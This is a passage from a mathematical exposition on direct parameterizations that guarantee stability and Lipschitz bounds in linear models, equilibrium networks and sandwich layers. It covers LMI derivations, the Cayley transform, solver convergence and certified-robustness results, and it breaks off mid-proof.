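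$$2x_{t+1}^\top(Ex_{t+1}-Fx_t)+x_t^\top Px_t-x_{t+1}^\top Px_{t+1}>0 .$$

The first term is zero for any trajectory of the model, so the energy $x^\top Px$ decreases. The LMI also implies that $E+E^\top$ is positive definite, so $E$ is invertible. Conversely, if $A$ is stable with certificate $P$, then $E=P$ and $F=PA$ satisfy the LMI by the Schur complement.

These coordinates repair the failure of averaging described earlier. The stable matrix with 0.5 and 2 in its first row and zeros in its second has the certificate $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,6)$, and its mirror image has $\mathrm{diag}(6,1)$. Averaging the two matrices directly gave an eigenvalue of 1.25. Averaging their $E$ and $F$ instead gives

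$$E=\begin{bmatrix}3.5&0\\0&3.5\end{bmatrix},\quad F=\begin{bmatrix}0.25&1\\1&0.25\end{bmatrix},$$

so the largest eigenvalue of $E^{-1}F$ is $1.25/3.5\approx0.36$ and the model is stable.

The convex description becomes a direct one in the same way as in the scalar case. For $n$ states, take a free $2n\times2n$ matrix $X$ and a free $n\times n$ matrix $R$, form $H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I$, cut it into four $n\times n$ blocks and set

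$$P=H_{22},\qquad F=H_{12},\qquad E=\tfrac12\,(H_{11}+H_{22}+R-R^\top).$$

Then $E+E^\top-P=H_{11}$, so the matrix in the LMI is $H$. $R$ can be arbitrary because $R-R^\top$ cancels in $E+E^\top$. In the scalar case, $R-R^\top$ is zero.

This step requires the separate variable $E$. If $E=P$ were fixed, the LMI would still describe every stable $A$, but its two diagonal blocks would have to be equal, which is seldom true of $X^\top X+\varepsilon I$. With $E$ free, any positive definite $H$ is acceptable.

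*Stable Linear Subspace Identification* (2023) adds a chosen upper bound $\rho\le1$ on the eigenvalue magnitudes by dividing one diagonal block by $\rho^2$. In the scalar formula this gives $a=2h_{21}/(h_{11}/\rho^2+h_{22})$, and the argument with the two means then gives $|a|<\rho$. With a small $\rho$, the effect of the model's initial state decays quickly.

Burer and Monteiro introduced the technique of writing a positive semidefinite matrix as the product of a factor and its transpose, which they used to solve large semidefinite programs. Those programs also impose linear equations on the matrix, which become quadratic equations in the factor that the solver must still enforce. Revay and colleagues avoid such equations because every entry of $H$ supplies part of the model or its certificate, so none has a prescribed value. Their recurrent networks use the same factorization with an extra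 block row and column for the activations.

### The Cayley transform

In the LMI for a deep feedforward network, the matrix must have zero blocks outside the diagonal band and diagonal multiplier blocks, but $X^\top X+\varepsilon I$ is generally full. Wang and Manchester keep this structure in their sandwich layers by building the matrix from factors with orthonormal columns, which they generate with the Cayley transform.

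Let $X$ be any $m\times m$ matrix and $Y$ any $n\times m$ matrix. These are new free matrices, unrelated to the $X$ above. Define

$$Z=X-X^\top+Y^\top Y,\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z)\\-2Y(I+Z)^{-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The inverse always exists, because $v^\top(I+Z)v=\|v\|^2+\|Yv\|^2$ is positive for every nonzero $v$.

The columns of $Q$ are orthonormal if $Q^\top Q=I$. The matrices $I-Z$ and $(I+Z)^{-1}$ commute, so

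$$Q^\top Q=(I+Z)^{-\top}\big[(I-Z)^\top(I-Z)+4Y^\top Y\big](I+Z)^{-1}.$$

The part $X-X^\top$ cancels in $Z+Z^\top$, which leaves $Z+Z^\top=2Y^\top Y$. The bracket is therefore

$$I-Z-Z^\top+Z^\top Z+2(Z+Z^\top)=(I+Z)^\top(I+Z),$$

and the outer factors cancel it to leave the identity.

With $m=n=1$ the transform gives the point

$$\left(\frac{1-y^2}{1+y^2},\ \frac{-2y}{1+y^2}\right)$$

on the unit circle. For $y=0.5$ this is $(0.6,-0.8)$. One point of the circle is missing, $(-1,0)$, which the formula approaches only as $y$ goes to infinity. In general the upper block of $Q$ cannot have the eigenvalue −1. Wang and Manchester's weights do not suffer from this gap, because different orthonormal factors can produce the same weights and one can always choose factors that avoid that eigenvalue.

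In the transform, $Z$ depends linearly on $X$ but quadratically on $Y$, so scaling $X$ affects $Z$ differently from scaling $Y$. Wang and Manchester therefore divide each matrix by its norm and train its scale as a separate parameter.

### What completeness covers

A parameterization is complete relative to a particular matrix inequality. A complete parameterization of linear systems covers every stable model, since the LMI holds for some $P$ and $E$ exactly when the model is stable. But the LMI for Lipschitz bounds is only a sufficient condition, so a complete parameterization can exclude networks that meet the bound. Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP inequality if and only if their formula can produce its weights. A complete parameterization with $\gamma=1$ still excludes the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$, although its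 Lipschitz constant is zero.

A direct parameterization can be useful even if it doesn't cover every stable matrix. The formula $A=V(I+V^\top V)^{-1/2}$ turns any square matrix $V$ into a matrix with spectral norm below 1, which guarantees stability. It cannot produce stable matrices with larger norms, such as the one above with 0.5 and 2 in its first row, whose norm is 2.06. But measuring the second state in units $\sqrt6$ times smaller changes the 2 to 0.82 and lowers the norm to 0.96. Every stable linear model has state coordinates in which the norm is below 1, so if the input and output matrices are also trainable, the formula can represent every input-output behavior of a stable linear model.

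Completeness in the original coordinates matters when the states have a physical meaning or when certain entries of $A$ must stay zero. *SIMBa* (2023) handles the second case by scaling a free matrix, which preserves its zeros, instead of using an LMI. It uses software to differentiate through the eigenvalue computation, and its parameterization also reaches every stable matrix.

### Costs

Direct parameterization replaces optimization over a convex set with a nonconvex problem. If the loss is convex in $E$, $F$ and $P$, a convex solver finds the global optimum under the LMI, but gradient descent on $X$ is not guaranteed to do so in general. *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (Levin, Kileel and Boumal, 2022) studies how much such a change of variables can worsen the optimization problem. Global minima of the original and parameterized problems always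 correspond. Writing a positive semidefinite matrix as $X^\top X$ also creates no false local minima, but it can create false stationary points where $X$ loses rank.

The scalar system has a stationary point at $X=0$, where $a=0$. All four derivatives of $a$ vanish there because $h_{21}$ is a sum of products of entries of $X$. Gradient descent that starts at this point never moves, whatever the target. A small random starting matrix avoids the problem, because moving $X$ away from zero raises $a$ in some directions and lowers it in others.

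Losing convexity is seldom decisive for neural networks, because their training problem is already nonconvex. Levin and colleagues note that for architectures used in practice, a local minimum over the weights may not be a local minimum among the functions the network can represent. This difficulty exists even in networks without Lipschitz or stability guarantees.

Direct parameterization is also redundant. Multiplying $X$ from the left by any rotation leaves $X^\top X$ unchanged, so infinitely many parameter values give the same model. The linear construction uses $4n^2$ numbers in $X$ and $n^2$ in $R$ for a state matrix with $n^2$ entries. In one test by Vanegas and colleagues, the whole model had 164 trainable parameters, compared with 64 with their projection, and the training set had only 300 samples. The errors of the two methods still overlapped, so the extra parameters did not clearly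 hurt the fit.

Each training step must also invert $E$ or $I+Z$, which takes computation that grows roughly with the cube of the matrix size. With 5 or 10 states the added time was negligible, and the direct parameterization's time per pass through the data was within about 3% of the penalty method's. Only training requires repeated inversion, since one can compute the final weights once and store them.

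The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps those inverses well behaved, but it also keeps the model away from the edge of stability. In the scalar example, $|a|$ is at most $s/(s+2\varepsilon)$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared entries of $X$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, reaching $a=0.999$ requires $s\approx2$, and reaching $a=0.99999$ requires $s\approx200$. No $X$ gives a perfect integrator, which has $a=1$. *Stable Linear Subspace Identification* makes $\varepsilon$ trainable by writing it as the exponential of an unconstrained parameter, so it can shrink but always stays positive.

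### Benefits

With direct parameterization, training needs neither a semidefinite solver nor a projection, so stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the usual optimizers for large networks, work without modification. The guarantee also holds at every iteration, so a user can stop training early, or even use the untrained model, without losing stability. A penalty method doesn't ensure this, and a projection or barrier method can do so only if it enforces the constraint at each step.

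Random sampling is equally simple, since it only requires drawing $\theta$ at random and applying the map. In the scalar example, filling $X$ with independent standard normal numbers makes $a$ almost uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Revay and colleagues propose this sampling method for echo state networks, which are recurrent models with random, fixed dynamics and a trainable output map. Because the dynamics are fixed, the output map can be fitted by ordinary least squares, but echo state networks work only if their random dynamics are stable. Sampling through a direct parameterization ensures stability without having to discard unstable models.

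## Equilibrium networks: existence of a solution and a Lipschitz bound

The factorization $X^\top X+\varepsilon I$, too full for a feedforward network's inequality, suits an equilibrium network, because any of its neurons may feed any other. Its hidden vector $z$ is the solution of an equation in which $z$ appears on both sides:

$$z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b),\qquad y=W_oz+b_y .$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output. You can think of $z$ as the limit of an infinitely deep network that applies the same layer repeatedly, if the values converge.

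An ordinary multilayer network is a special case. For two hidden layers, stack their activations in $z=(z_1,z_2)$ and set

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\W_1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{bmatrix}W_0\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The equation then becomes $z_1=\sigma(W_0x+b_0)$ and $z_2=\sigma(W_1z_1+b_1)$, which one solves by computing $z_1$ first and then $z_2$. With more layers, $W$ is larger but still zero on and above its block diagonal.

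### Equations with no solution or several

For a general $W$, the equation may have no solution or more than one. An example is the single ReLU neuron $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(2z+c)$. For $c=1$ there is no solution, because $2z+1>z$ for every $z\ge0$. For $c=-1$ there are two, $z=0$ and $z=1$. If the weight 2 is replaced by any $w<1$, there is exactly one solution for every $c$, which is $c/(1-w)$ when $c$ is positive and zero otherwise.

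A network is well-posed if its equation has exactly one solution for every input and bias. Revay and colleagues proved in 2020 that this holds if some positive diagonal multiplier $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda\succ0 .$$

For one neuron the condition is $2\lambda(1-w)>0$, or $w<1$.

Uniqueness follows from the slope constraint. Suppose two solutions exist for the same input, with difference $\Delta z$. The inputs to the neurons differ by $\Delta v=W\Delta z$, so the weighted slope constraint gives

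$$0\le\Delta z^\top\Lambda(W\Delta z-\Delta z)=-\tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top(2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda)\,\Delta z .$$

The right-hand side is negative unless $\Delta z=0$, so the two solutions are the same.

For existence, Revay and colleagues turn the equation into an optimization problem. Every slope-restricted activation has a convex function $f$ such that $\sigma(v)$ is the value of $z$ that minimizes $\tfrac12(z-v)^2+f(z)$. For ReLU, $f$ is zero when $z\ge0$ and infinite otherwise. They state that the network's solution minimizes

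$$J(z)=\tfrac12z^\top\Lambda(I-W)z-z^\top\Lambda(Ux+b)+\sum_i\lambda_if(z_i),$$

which is strongly convex under the condition above and therefore has exactly one minimizer.

This equivalence holds only if $\Lambda W$ is symmetric, because the quadratic term of $J$ depends only on the symmetric part of $\Lambda W$, while the network's equation also depends on the antisymmetric part. For example, a network with two layers of one ReLU neuron each, a weight of 1 between the neurons, and $Ux+b=(1,0)$ gives $z=(1,1)$, but the minimizer of $J$ for $\Lambda=I$ is $(4/3,\,2/3)$. No multiplier makes $\Lambda W$ symmetric for a layered network with nonzero weights between its layers, so the optimization argument fails for these networks, which are the most familiar special case.

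The theorem itself is still true, because a damped iteration proves existence without symmetry. For ReLU, choose a step size $\alpha>0$ and repeat

$$z\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z-\alpha(z-Wz-Ux-b)\big).$$

If a vector stays fixed under this step, its positive entries equal those of $Wz+Ux+b$, and its zero entries belong to entries of $Wz+Ux+b$ that are not positive. It therefore solves the network's equation. Now measure length by $\|z\|_\Lambda^2=z^\top\Lambda z$. Let $m>0$ be the largest number for which $\tfrac12(2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda)\succeq m\Lambda$, and let $L$ be the most that $I-W$ can stretch a vector in this length. One step multiplies the squared distance between any two vectors by at most

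$$1-2\alpha m+\alpha^2L^2,$$

since ReLU never moves two numbers apart. The factor is below 1 when $\alpha<2m/L^2$. A map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, by Banach's theorem, so the network has exactly one solution. For other activations, the minimizer of $\tfrac12(z-v)^2+\alpha f(z)$ takes the place of ReLU.

Revay and colleagues give a second proof that does not require symmetry. They show that the differential equation $\dot v=-v+W\sigma(v)+Ux+b$ is contracting, so all its trajectories approach a single resting point, which gives the solution.

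In *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a network whose equilibrium does solve an optimization problem. They use each weight matrix twice, in $z=W^\top\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$. If the norm of $W$ is at most 1, the solution minimizes an explicit convex function. When they chain several such layers in a loop, the symmetry needed for this is present only with two layers. With three or more, the solution generally satisfies only a weaker condition, a monotone inclusion, which the damped iteration can also solve.

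### The earlier condition with equal multipliers

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, had already guaranteed a unique solution under the condition $2I-W-W^\top\succ0$, which is the condition above with $\Lambda=I$. Their networks are known as monDEQs. Revay and colleagues compare the two conditions on

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0&a\\0&b\end{bmatrix}.$$

With $\Lambda=I$, the matrix to test is

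$$\begin{bmatrix}2&-a\\-a&2(1-b)\end{bmatrix},$$

which is positive definite when $a^2<4(1-b)$. With $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(1,\lambda)$, the lower-right entry becomes $2\lambda(1-b)$, and a large enough $\lambda$ satisfies the condition whenever $b<1$. For $a=10$ and $b=0.5$, the first test fails, while any $\lambda$ above 50 passes the second.

The value of $a$ should not matter here, because the second neuron feeds back only to itself, through $b$, and the first only receives the output of the second. For ReLU, $b<1$ is also necessary, as the one-neuron example shows. With $b=0$, the matrix describes an ordinary two-layer network, yet the condition with $\Lambda=I$ still excludes weights of magnitude 2 or more between the layers.

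For ReLU networks, however, the extra freedom only rescales the hidden units. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output equally, so one can replace $W$ by $\Lambda^{1/2}W\Lambda^{-1/2}$, rescale $U$, $b$ and $W_o$ to match, and obtain the same function from weights that satisfy the condition with $\Lambda=I$. Compared with a free diagonal $\Lambda$, Winston and Kolter's parameterization therefore loses no ReLU functions as long as the other weights are unconstrained, although Xie and colleagues warned that it may greatly weaken an equilibrium network. A free $\Lambda$ does matter for activations such as tanh, which do not scale in this way.

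### Adding the Lipschitz bound

Two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$ give $\Delta v=W\Delta z+U\Delta x$ and $\Delta y=W_o\Delta z$. As with LipSDP, it suffices that

$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\tfrac1\gamma\|\Delta y\|^2\ \ge\ 2\,\Delta z^\top\Lambda(\Delta v-\Delta z)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. Substitute for $\Delta v$ and $\Delta y$ and move everything to the left. For a given $\Delta z$, the expression is smallest at $\Delta x=\tfrac1\gamma U^\top\Lambda\Delta z$. Inserting this value leaves a quadratic form in $\Delta z$ alone, which is nonnegative if

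$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda-\tfrac1\gamma W_o^\top W_o-\tfrac1\gamma\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda\ \succ0 .$$

The two subtracted terms are positive semidefinite, so this condition also implies well-posedness. Networks that satisfy it are Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks (LBENs).

The direct parameterization solves the inequality for $W$. The free parameters are $U$, $W_o$, the biases, a square matrix $V$, a square matrix $N$ and a vector $d$. Set $\Psi=\mathrm{diag}(e^{d_1},\dots,e^{d_n})$ and

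$$W=I-\Psi\Big(\tfrac1{2\gamma}W_o^\top W_o+\tfrac1{2\gamma}\Psi^{-1}UU^\top\Psi^{-1}+V^\top V+\varepsilon I+N-N^\top\Big).$$

To check it, take $\Lambda=\Psi^{-1}$. Then $\Lambda(I-W)$ equals the expression in the large parentheses. Adding its transpose doubles the symmetric terms and cancels $N-N^\top$:

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda=\tfrac1\gamma W_o^\top W_o+\tfrac1\gamma\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda+2V^\top V+2\varepsilon I .$$

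Subtracting the two terms in the Lipschitz condition leaves $2V^\top V+2\varepsilon I$, which is positive definite for every choice of the free parameters. Conversely, the formula can produce every $W$ that satisfies the inequality, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Without the first two terms in the parentheses, the network is well-posed but has no prescribed $\gamma$.

With one neuron, one can see how the formula limits sensitivity. Where ReLU is active, the slope from $x$ to $y$ is $uw_o/(1-w)$. The formula makes

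$$1-w\ \ge\ \frac1{2\gamma}\Big(\psi w_o^2+\frac{u^2}{\psi}\Big)\ \ge\ \frac{|uw_o|}{\gamma},$$

where the last step is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. The slope is therefore at most $\gamma$ in magnitude. If $u=2$, $w_o=1$ and $\gamma=1$, a direct path from input to output would have slope 2. The formula with $\psi=1$, $V=0$ and negligible $\varepsilon$ gives $w=-1.5$, and this negative feedback lowers the slope to 0.8. With $\psi=2$, $w$ is −1 and the slope is exactly 1.

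### Computing the solution

Iterating $z \leftarrow \sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$ may not converge, even for a well-posed network. For example, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-5z+1)$ has the solution 1/6, but the iteration started at 0 alternates between 0 and 1. From the same start, the damped step with $\alpha=0.25$ gives 0, 0.25, 0.125, 0.1875, …, which converges to 1/6.

Damping is slow when $L$ is large, because $\alpha$ must then be small. Winston and Kolter preferred Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which treats the linear part of the equation and the activation in alternating steps. It keeps an auxiliary vector $u$, unrelated to the weight above, and repeats

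$$\begin{aligned}
s&=2z-u,\\
h&=\big(I+\alpha(I-W)\big)^{-1}\big(s+\alpha(Ux+b)\big),\\
u&\leftarrow2h-s,\\
z&\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(u),
\end{aligned}$$

again with a suitable replacement for other activations. It converges for every $\alpha>0$, though the speed depends on $\alpha$. The price is the matrix inverse, which one can compute once and reuse for every iteration and every example until the weights change. For circular convolutions, the fast Fourier transform splits the inverse into many small ones.

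On a trained image classifier, Winston and Kolter found that damping failed for $\alpha$ above 0.125, while a well-tuned Peaceman-Rachford iteration converged much faster. The number of iterations grew during training because $L$ grew. They also trained networks of the same form with Broyden's method, a general root-finder that is not guaranteed to converge here. Those networks diverged within a few passes through the data, even when $W$ had the monotone parameterization, which guarantees that a solution exists.

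Revay and colleagues used a different solver, FISTA, for convolutional LBENs because it does not need the inverse. FISTA is an accelerated method for convex minimization, so its standard convergence proof covers only the symmetric case. If it converges, it converges to the network's solution.

### Gradients without stored iterations

Training needs the derivative of $z$ with respect to the weights, but it does not need to differentiate through the solver's steps. Suppose a small change in the parameters changes the neurons' inputs by $q$ while $z$ is held fixed. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

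$$dz=J(W\,dz+q),\qquad dz=(I-JW)^{-1}J\,q,$$

where the diagonal matrix $J$ contains the activation slopes at the solution. Only the solution has to stay in memory, however many steps the solver took.

The matrix $I-JW$ is invertible for the same reason that the solution is unique. If $p=JWp$ for some vector $p$, then $p$ and $Wp$ satisfy the slope constraint, with $p$ as the output difference and $Wp$ as the input difference. The well-posedness condition then implies $p=0$. In practice, software solves a linear system with the transposed matrix. Winston and Kolter solve this system by splitting too, so that the backward pass can reuse the matrix inverse computed in the forward pass.

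### The effect of solver tolerance

The certificate applies to the exact solution, but a solver stops early. If every returned hidden vector is within $\delta$ of the exact one, the computed outputs satisfy only

$$\|\hat y_a-\hat y_b\|\le\gamma\|x_a-x_b\|+2\|W_o\|\delta .$$

The computed outputs for two very close inputs can therefore differ by more than $\gamma$ times the distance between the inputs. A classifier's certificate can still be sound if the required lead of the top score rises from $\sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt2\,(\gamma\varepsilon+2\|W_o\|\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation size.

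$\delta$ can be much larger than the solver's stopping tolerance. Solvers usually stop when the last step is small relative to $z$, but if each step removes only 1% of the remaining error, a last step of length $10^{-4}$ can leave an error of about $10^{-2}$. The residual $e=\hat v-W\hat z-Ux-b$, where $\hat z=\sigma(\hat v)$ is the solver's output, gives a reliable bound on the error. Since $\hat z$ is the exact solution for the bias $b+e$, the slope constraint gives $\|\hat z-z\|_\Lambda\le\|e\|_\Lambda/m$.

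Revay and colleagues used a tolerance of $10^{-2}$ in training and $10^{-4}$ in evaluation. Their certified values make no allowance for the remaining error.

### The 2020 experiments

Winston and Kolter compared monDEQs with neural ODEs, which compute their output by solving a differential equation and also have unique solutions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, a monDEQ with 172,000 parameters reached 74.0% accuracy, against 58.9% for the better neural ODE variant of the same size. A monDEQ with a million parameters and augmented training data reached 89%. These results showed that a network with a guaranteed equilibrium could learn to classify images, but gave little evidence about its robustness.

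Revay and colleagues tested robustness on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using networks with 80 ReLU neurons. They attacked each network with one gradient-based step of limited Euclidean length. They also used attacks to search for the largest sensitivity, which gave a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Model | Certified bound | Largest observed | Error, no attack | Error, attack up to 5 | Error, attack up to 10 |
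|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |
| monDEQ | not computed | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

At $\gamma=1$ and below, the observed sensitivity was 86% to 93% of the certified bound, so the bound was nearly tight. At $\gamma=5$ it was only 58%. Lowering the bound from 5 to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point and cut the error under the smaller attack by more than half. Under large attacks, the LBEN with $\gamma=5$ did worse than the unconstrained network. One-step attacks are weak, so a determined attacker could cause larger errors than those measured.

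An LBEN took 14.8 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 16.1 seconds for the unconstrained equilibrium network, so the bound added no measurable training time, unlike in the solver-based training of Pauli and colleagues. Both kinds of network still required solving an equation for every input.

The bound was looser on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A convolutional LBEN with a Lipschitz bound of $\gamma=2$ had an observed sensitivity of 0.8, compared with 8.3 for a convolutional monDEQ. The LBEN's error was higher without attacks (22.75% versus 19.5%) but lower under attacks of length up to 10 (56% versus 72%). Revay and colleagues suggest that the gap between the observed 0.8 and the bound of 2 may come from the more restricted multipliers they used for convolutions.

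### Other Lipschitz layers as special cases

If the symmetric part of $I-W$ in a monDEQ is at least $mI$, the slope constraint gives $m\|\Delta z\|^2\le\Delta z^\top U\Delta x$, so the hidden vector changes by at most $\|U\|/m$ times the change in the input. *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* derived this kind of Lipschitz bound because other bounds grow with depth, which makes them useless for an infinitely deep network. According to *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021), this bound was then the only available tool for certifying equilibrium models.

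Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed that monDEQs and several explicit Lipschitz networks are LBENs with the same prescribed bound. The LBEN condition uses a strict inequality to guarantee a unique solution, but these networks may satisfy it only with equality. If a network is already known to be well-posed, as every feedforward network is, the non-strict inequality is enough for the Lipschitz bound.

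One of these explicit networks consists of SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which compute

$$x_{n+1}=x_n-2W_nT_n^{-1}\sigma(W_n^\top x_n+b_n),\qquad W_n^\top W_n\preceq T_n,$$

with $T_n$ diagonal. Each layer has Lipschitz bound 1. Havens and colleagues collect the input and all the activations in one vector $z$, with the identity as the activation for the input, and find that $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(I,2T_0^{-1},2T_1^{-1},\dots)$ satisfies the LBEN condition with $\gamma=1$. Similar conversions cover almost-orthogonal layers, which rescale a free weight matrix to norm at most 1, and the sandwich layers of Wang and Manchester.

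The conversion lets one train an explicit network first and then continue training it as an LBEN. Havens and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy counts the images whose correct classification the bound guarantees against every perturbation of the given length:

| Model | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% |
| LBEN from random weights | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% |
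| LBEN started from the SLL network | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% |

The LBEN family contains the SLL network, yet an LBEN trained from random weights ended 20 points below it. A larger set of permitted networks therefore helps little if gradient descent doesn't find the good ones. Havens and colleagues attribute the difference to SLL's convolution structure, which suits images. Continuing to train the SLL network as an LBEN improved it only slightly, and their main comparison doesn't include an SLL network given the same 40 extra passes through the data.

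Havens and colleagues also explain why these results fell short of the best explicit networks of the time. Solving an equation for every input takes a lot of computation, so they kept the networks small. The square roots and inverses in the conversion turn a 3×3 convolution kernel into one as large as the image, which prevented them from using larger images. Designers of fast dynamical models remove the equilibrium layer to avoid solving an equation for every input.

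### Fixed-point models in 2026

Later work has focused more on making the iteration converge than on certifying the finished network. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026), Sato and Iiduka control the Lipschitz constant of the layer that the solver iterates, to address the long computing times of equilibrium models whose fixed-point iterations have no convergence guarantee. Plain iteration converges if this constant is below 1, but that requirement is stricter than the LBEN condition. For example, it excludes the neuron with weight −5, which is well-posed and only needs a damped solver.

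Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, studies language models that apply one block many times to an internal state and add the encoded input $u$ at every step. He shows that this is an instance of Halpern iteration,

$$z\leftarrow\beta u+(1-\beta)\,T(z),$$

with $\beta=\tfrac12$. The update is a contraction if the Lipschitz constant of $T$ is below $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 2 in this case. That seems to allow a block that stretches distances. But $T(z)$ stands for the trained block evaluated at $2z$, so its Lipschitz constant is twice the block's, and the block itself still needs a constant below 1.

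Because of the contraction, developers can train such models by differentiating through only the last few steps. If each step shrinks distances by a factor $q<1$, Pethick's bound on the error from ignoring all but the last $H$ steps is proportional to $q^H$, however many steps came before. To control the constant, he derives limits on the weights. SwiGLU, a common block that multiplies two branches together, needs limits on the length of each row of the gate and value matrices, in addition to limits on the spectral norms.

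## Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester found a factorization for feedforward networks, which have no equilibrium equation to solve. It preserves the zero blocks of the matrix in the Lipschitz inequality, whereas the form $X^\top X+\varepsilon I$ would fill them in.

### Factoring the inequality

Write the network as

$$z_0=x,\qquad z_{k+1}=\sigma(W_kz_k+b_k),\qquad y=W_Lz_L+b_L ,$$

and give the neurons fed by $W_k$ the multiplier $\Lambda_k$. For two hidden layers, $L=2$ and the LMI is

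$$H=\begin{bmatrix}\gamma I&-W_0^\top\Lambda_0&0&0\\-\Lambda_0W_0&2\Lambda_0&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&0\\0&-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\\0&0&-W_2&\gamma I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

This is the earlier inequality for deeper networks, divided by $\gamma$, with a Schur complement that gives the output weights their own row.

Any matrix of the form $PP^\top$ is positive semidefinite. To get the zeros in the right places, let $P$ have blocks only on its diagonal and directly below it:

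$$P=\begin{bmatrix}\sqrt\gamma I&0&0&0\\-V_0&D_0&0&0\\0&-V_1&D_1&0\\0&0&-V_2&D_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The diagonal blocks of $PP^\top$, apart from the first, are $V_kV_k^\top+D_kD_k^\top$. The blocks directly below the diagonal are $-V_kD_{k-1}^\top$, except the first, which is $-\sqrt\gamma V_0$. Blocks further from the diagonal are zero.

One requirement remains. The multipliers are diagonal matrices, so $V_kV_k^\top+D_kD_k^\top$ must be diagonal too. Here the Cayley transform helps. From free matrices $X_k$ and $Y_k$ it produces a matrix with orthonormal columns, whose upper and lower parts Wang and Manchester name $A_k^\top$ and $B_k^\top$. Orthonormality then means

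$$A_kA_k^\top+B_kB_k^\top=I .$$

Let $d_k$ be a free vector and $\Psi_k=\mathrm{diag}(e^{d_k})$. Setting $D_k=\sqrt2\,\Psi_kA_k$ and $V_k=\sqrt2\,\Psi_kB_k$ makes the diagonal block $2\Psi_k^2$, so the multiplier is $\Lambda_k=\Psi_k^2$. The last row uses $D_L=\sqrt\gamma A_L$ and $V_L=\sqrt\gamma B_L$ instead, because its diagonal block must equal $\gamma I$.

Comparing the blocks below the diagonal of $PP^\top$ with those of $H$ gives the weights:

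$$W_0=\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\Psi_0^{-1}B_0,\qquad W_k=2\Psi_k^{-1}B_kA_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1},\qquad W_L=\sqrt{2\gamma}\,B_LA_{L-1}^\top\Psi_{L-1},$$

where the middle formula holds for $0<k<L$. (Wang and Manchester's main text gives the multiplier as $\tfrac12\Psi_k^2$, which does not fit their first and last weights. Their appendix uses $\Psi_k^2$.)

Neighbouring weight matrices share parameters. $B_0$ appears in $W_0$ and $A_0$ in $W_1$, but both come from the same $X_0$ and $Y_0$. For any vector $w$ of length 1 with one entry per neuron,

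$$\|A_0^\top w\|^2+\|B_0^\top w\|^2=1 .$$

A combination of neurons that responds strongly to the input therefore has only a weak effect on the next layer.

The earlier two-neuron network $\sigma(x+b_1)-\sigma(x+b_2)$ is an extreme case. With $\gamma=1$ and $\Psi_0=I$, it comes from

$$B_0=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_0=\frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B_1=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

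The formulas give the weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The input drives the sum of the two neurons at full strength, so $A_0$ removes the sum and passes on only the difference.

### The layer and its proof

The shared parameters are awkward in software that builds networks one layer at a time. A change of variables separates them. Replace the activations $z_k$ by $h_k=\sqrt2\,A_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}z_k$ for $k\ge1$, and set $h_0=\sqrt\gamma\,x$. Each hidden layer then has the form

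$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh_{\text{in}}+b\big),$$

and the output is $y=\sqrt\gamma\,B_Lh_L+b_L$. Wang and Manchester call this a sandwich layer, since the activation sits between two matrices. Every layer now has its own $A$, $B$ and $\Psi$.

The layer has Lipschitz bound 1. To see this, take two inputs that differ by $\Delta h$, let $\Delta z$ be the resulting difference in the activations, and write $w=\Psi\Delta z$. The slope constraint with multiplier $\Psi^2$ gives

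$$\|w\|^2\le\sqrt2\,w^\top B\,\Delta h .$$

Since $AA^\top=I-BB^\top$, the squared output difference is

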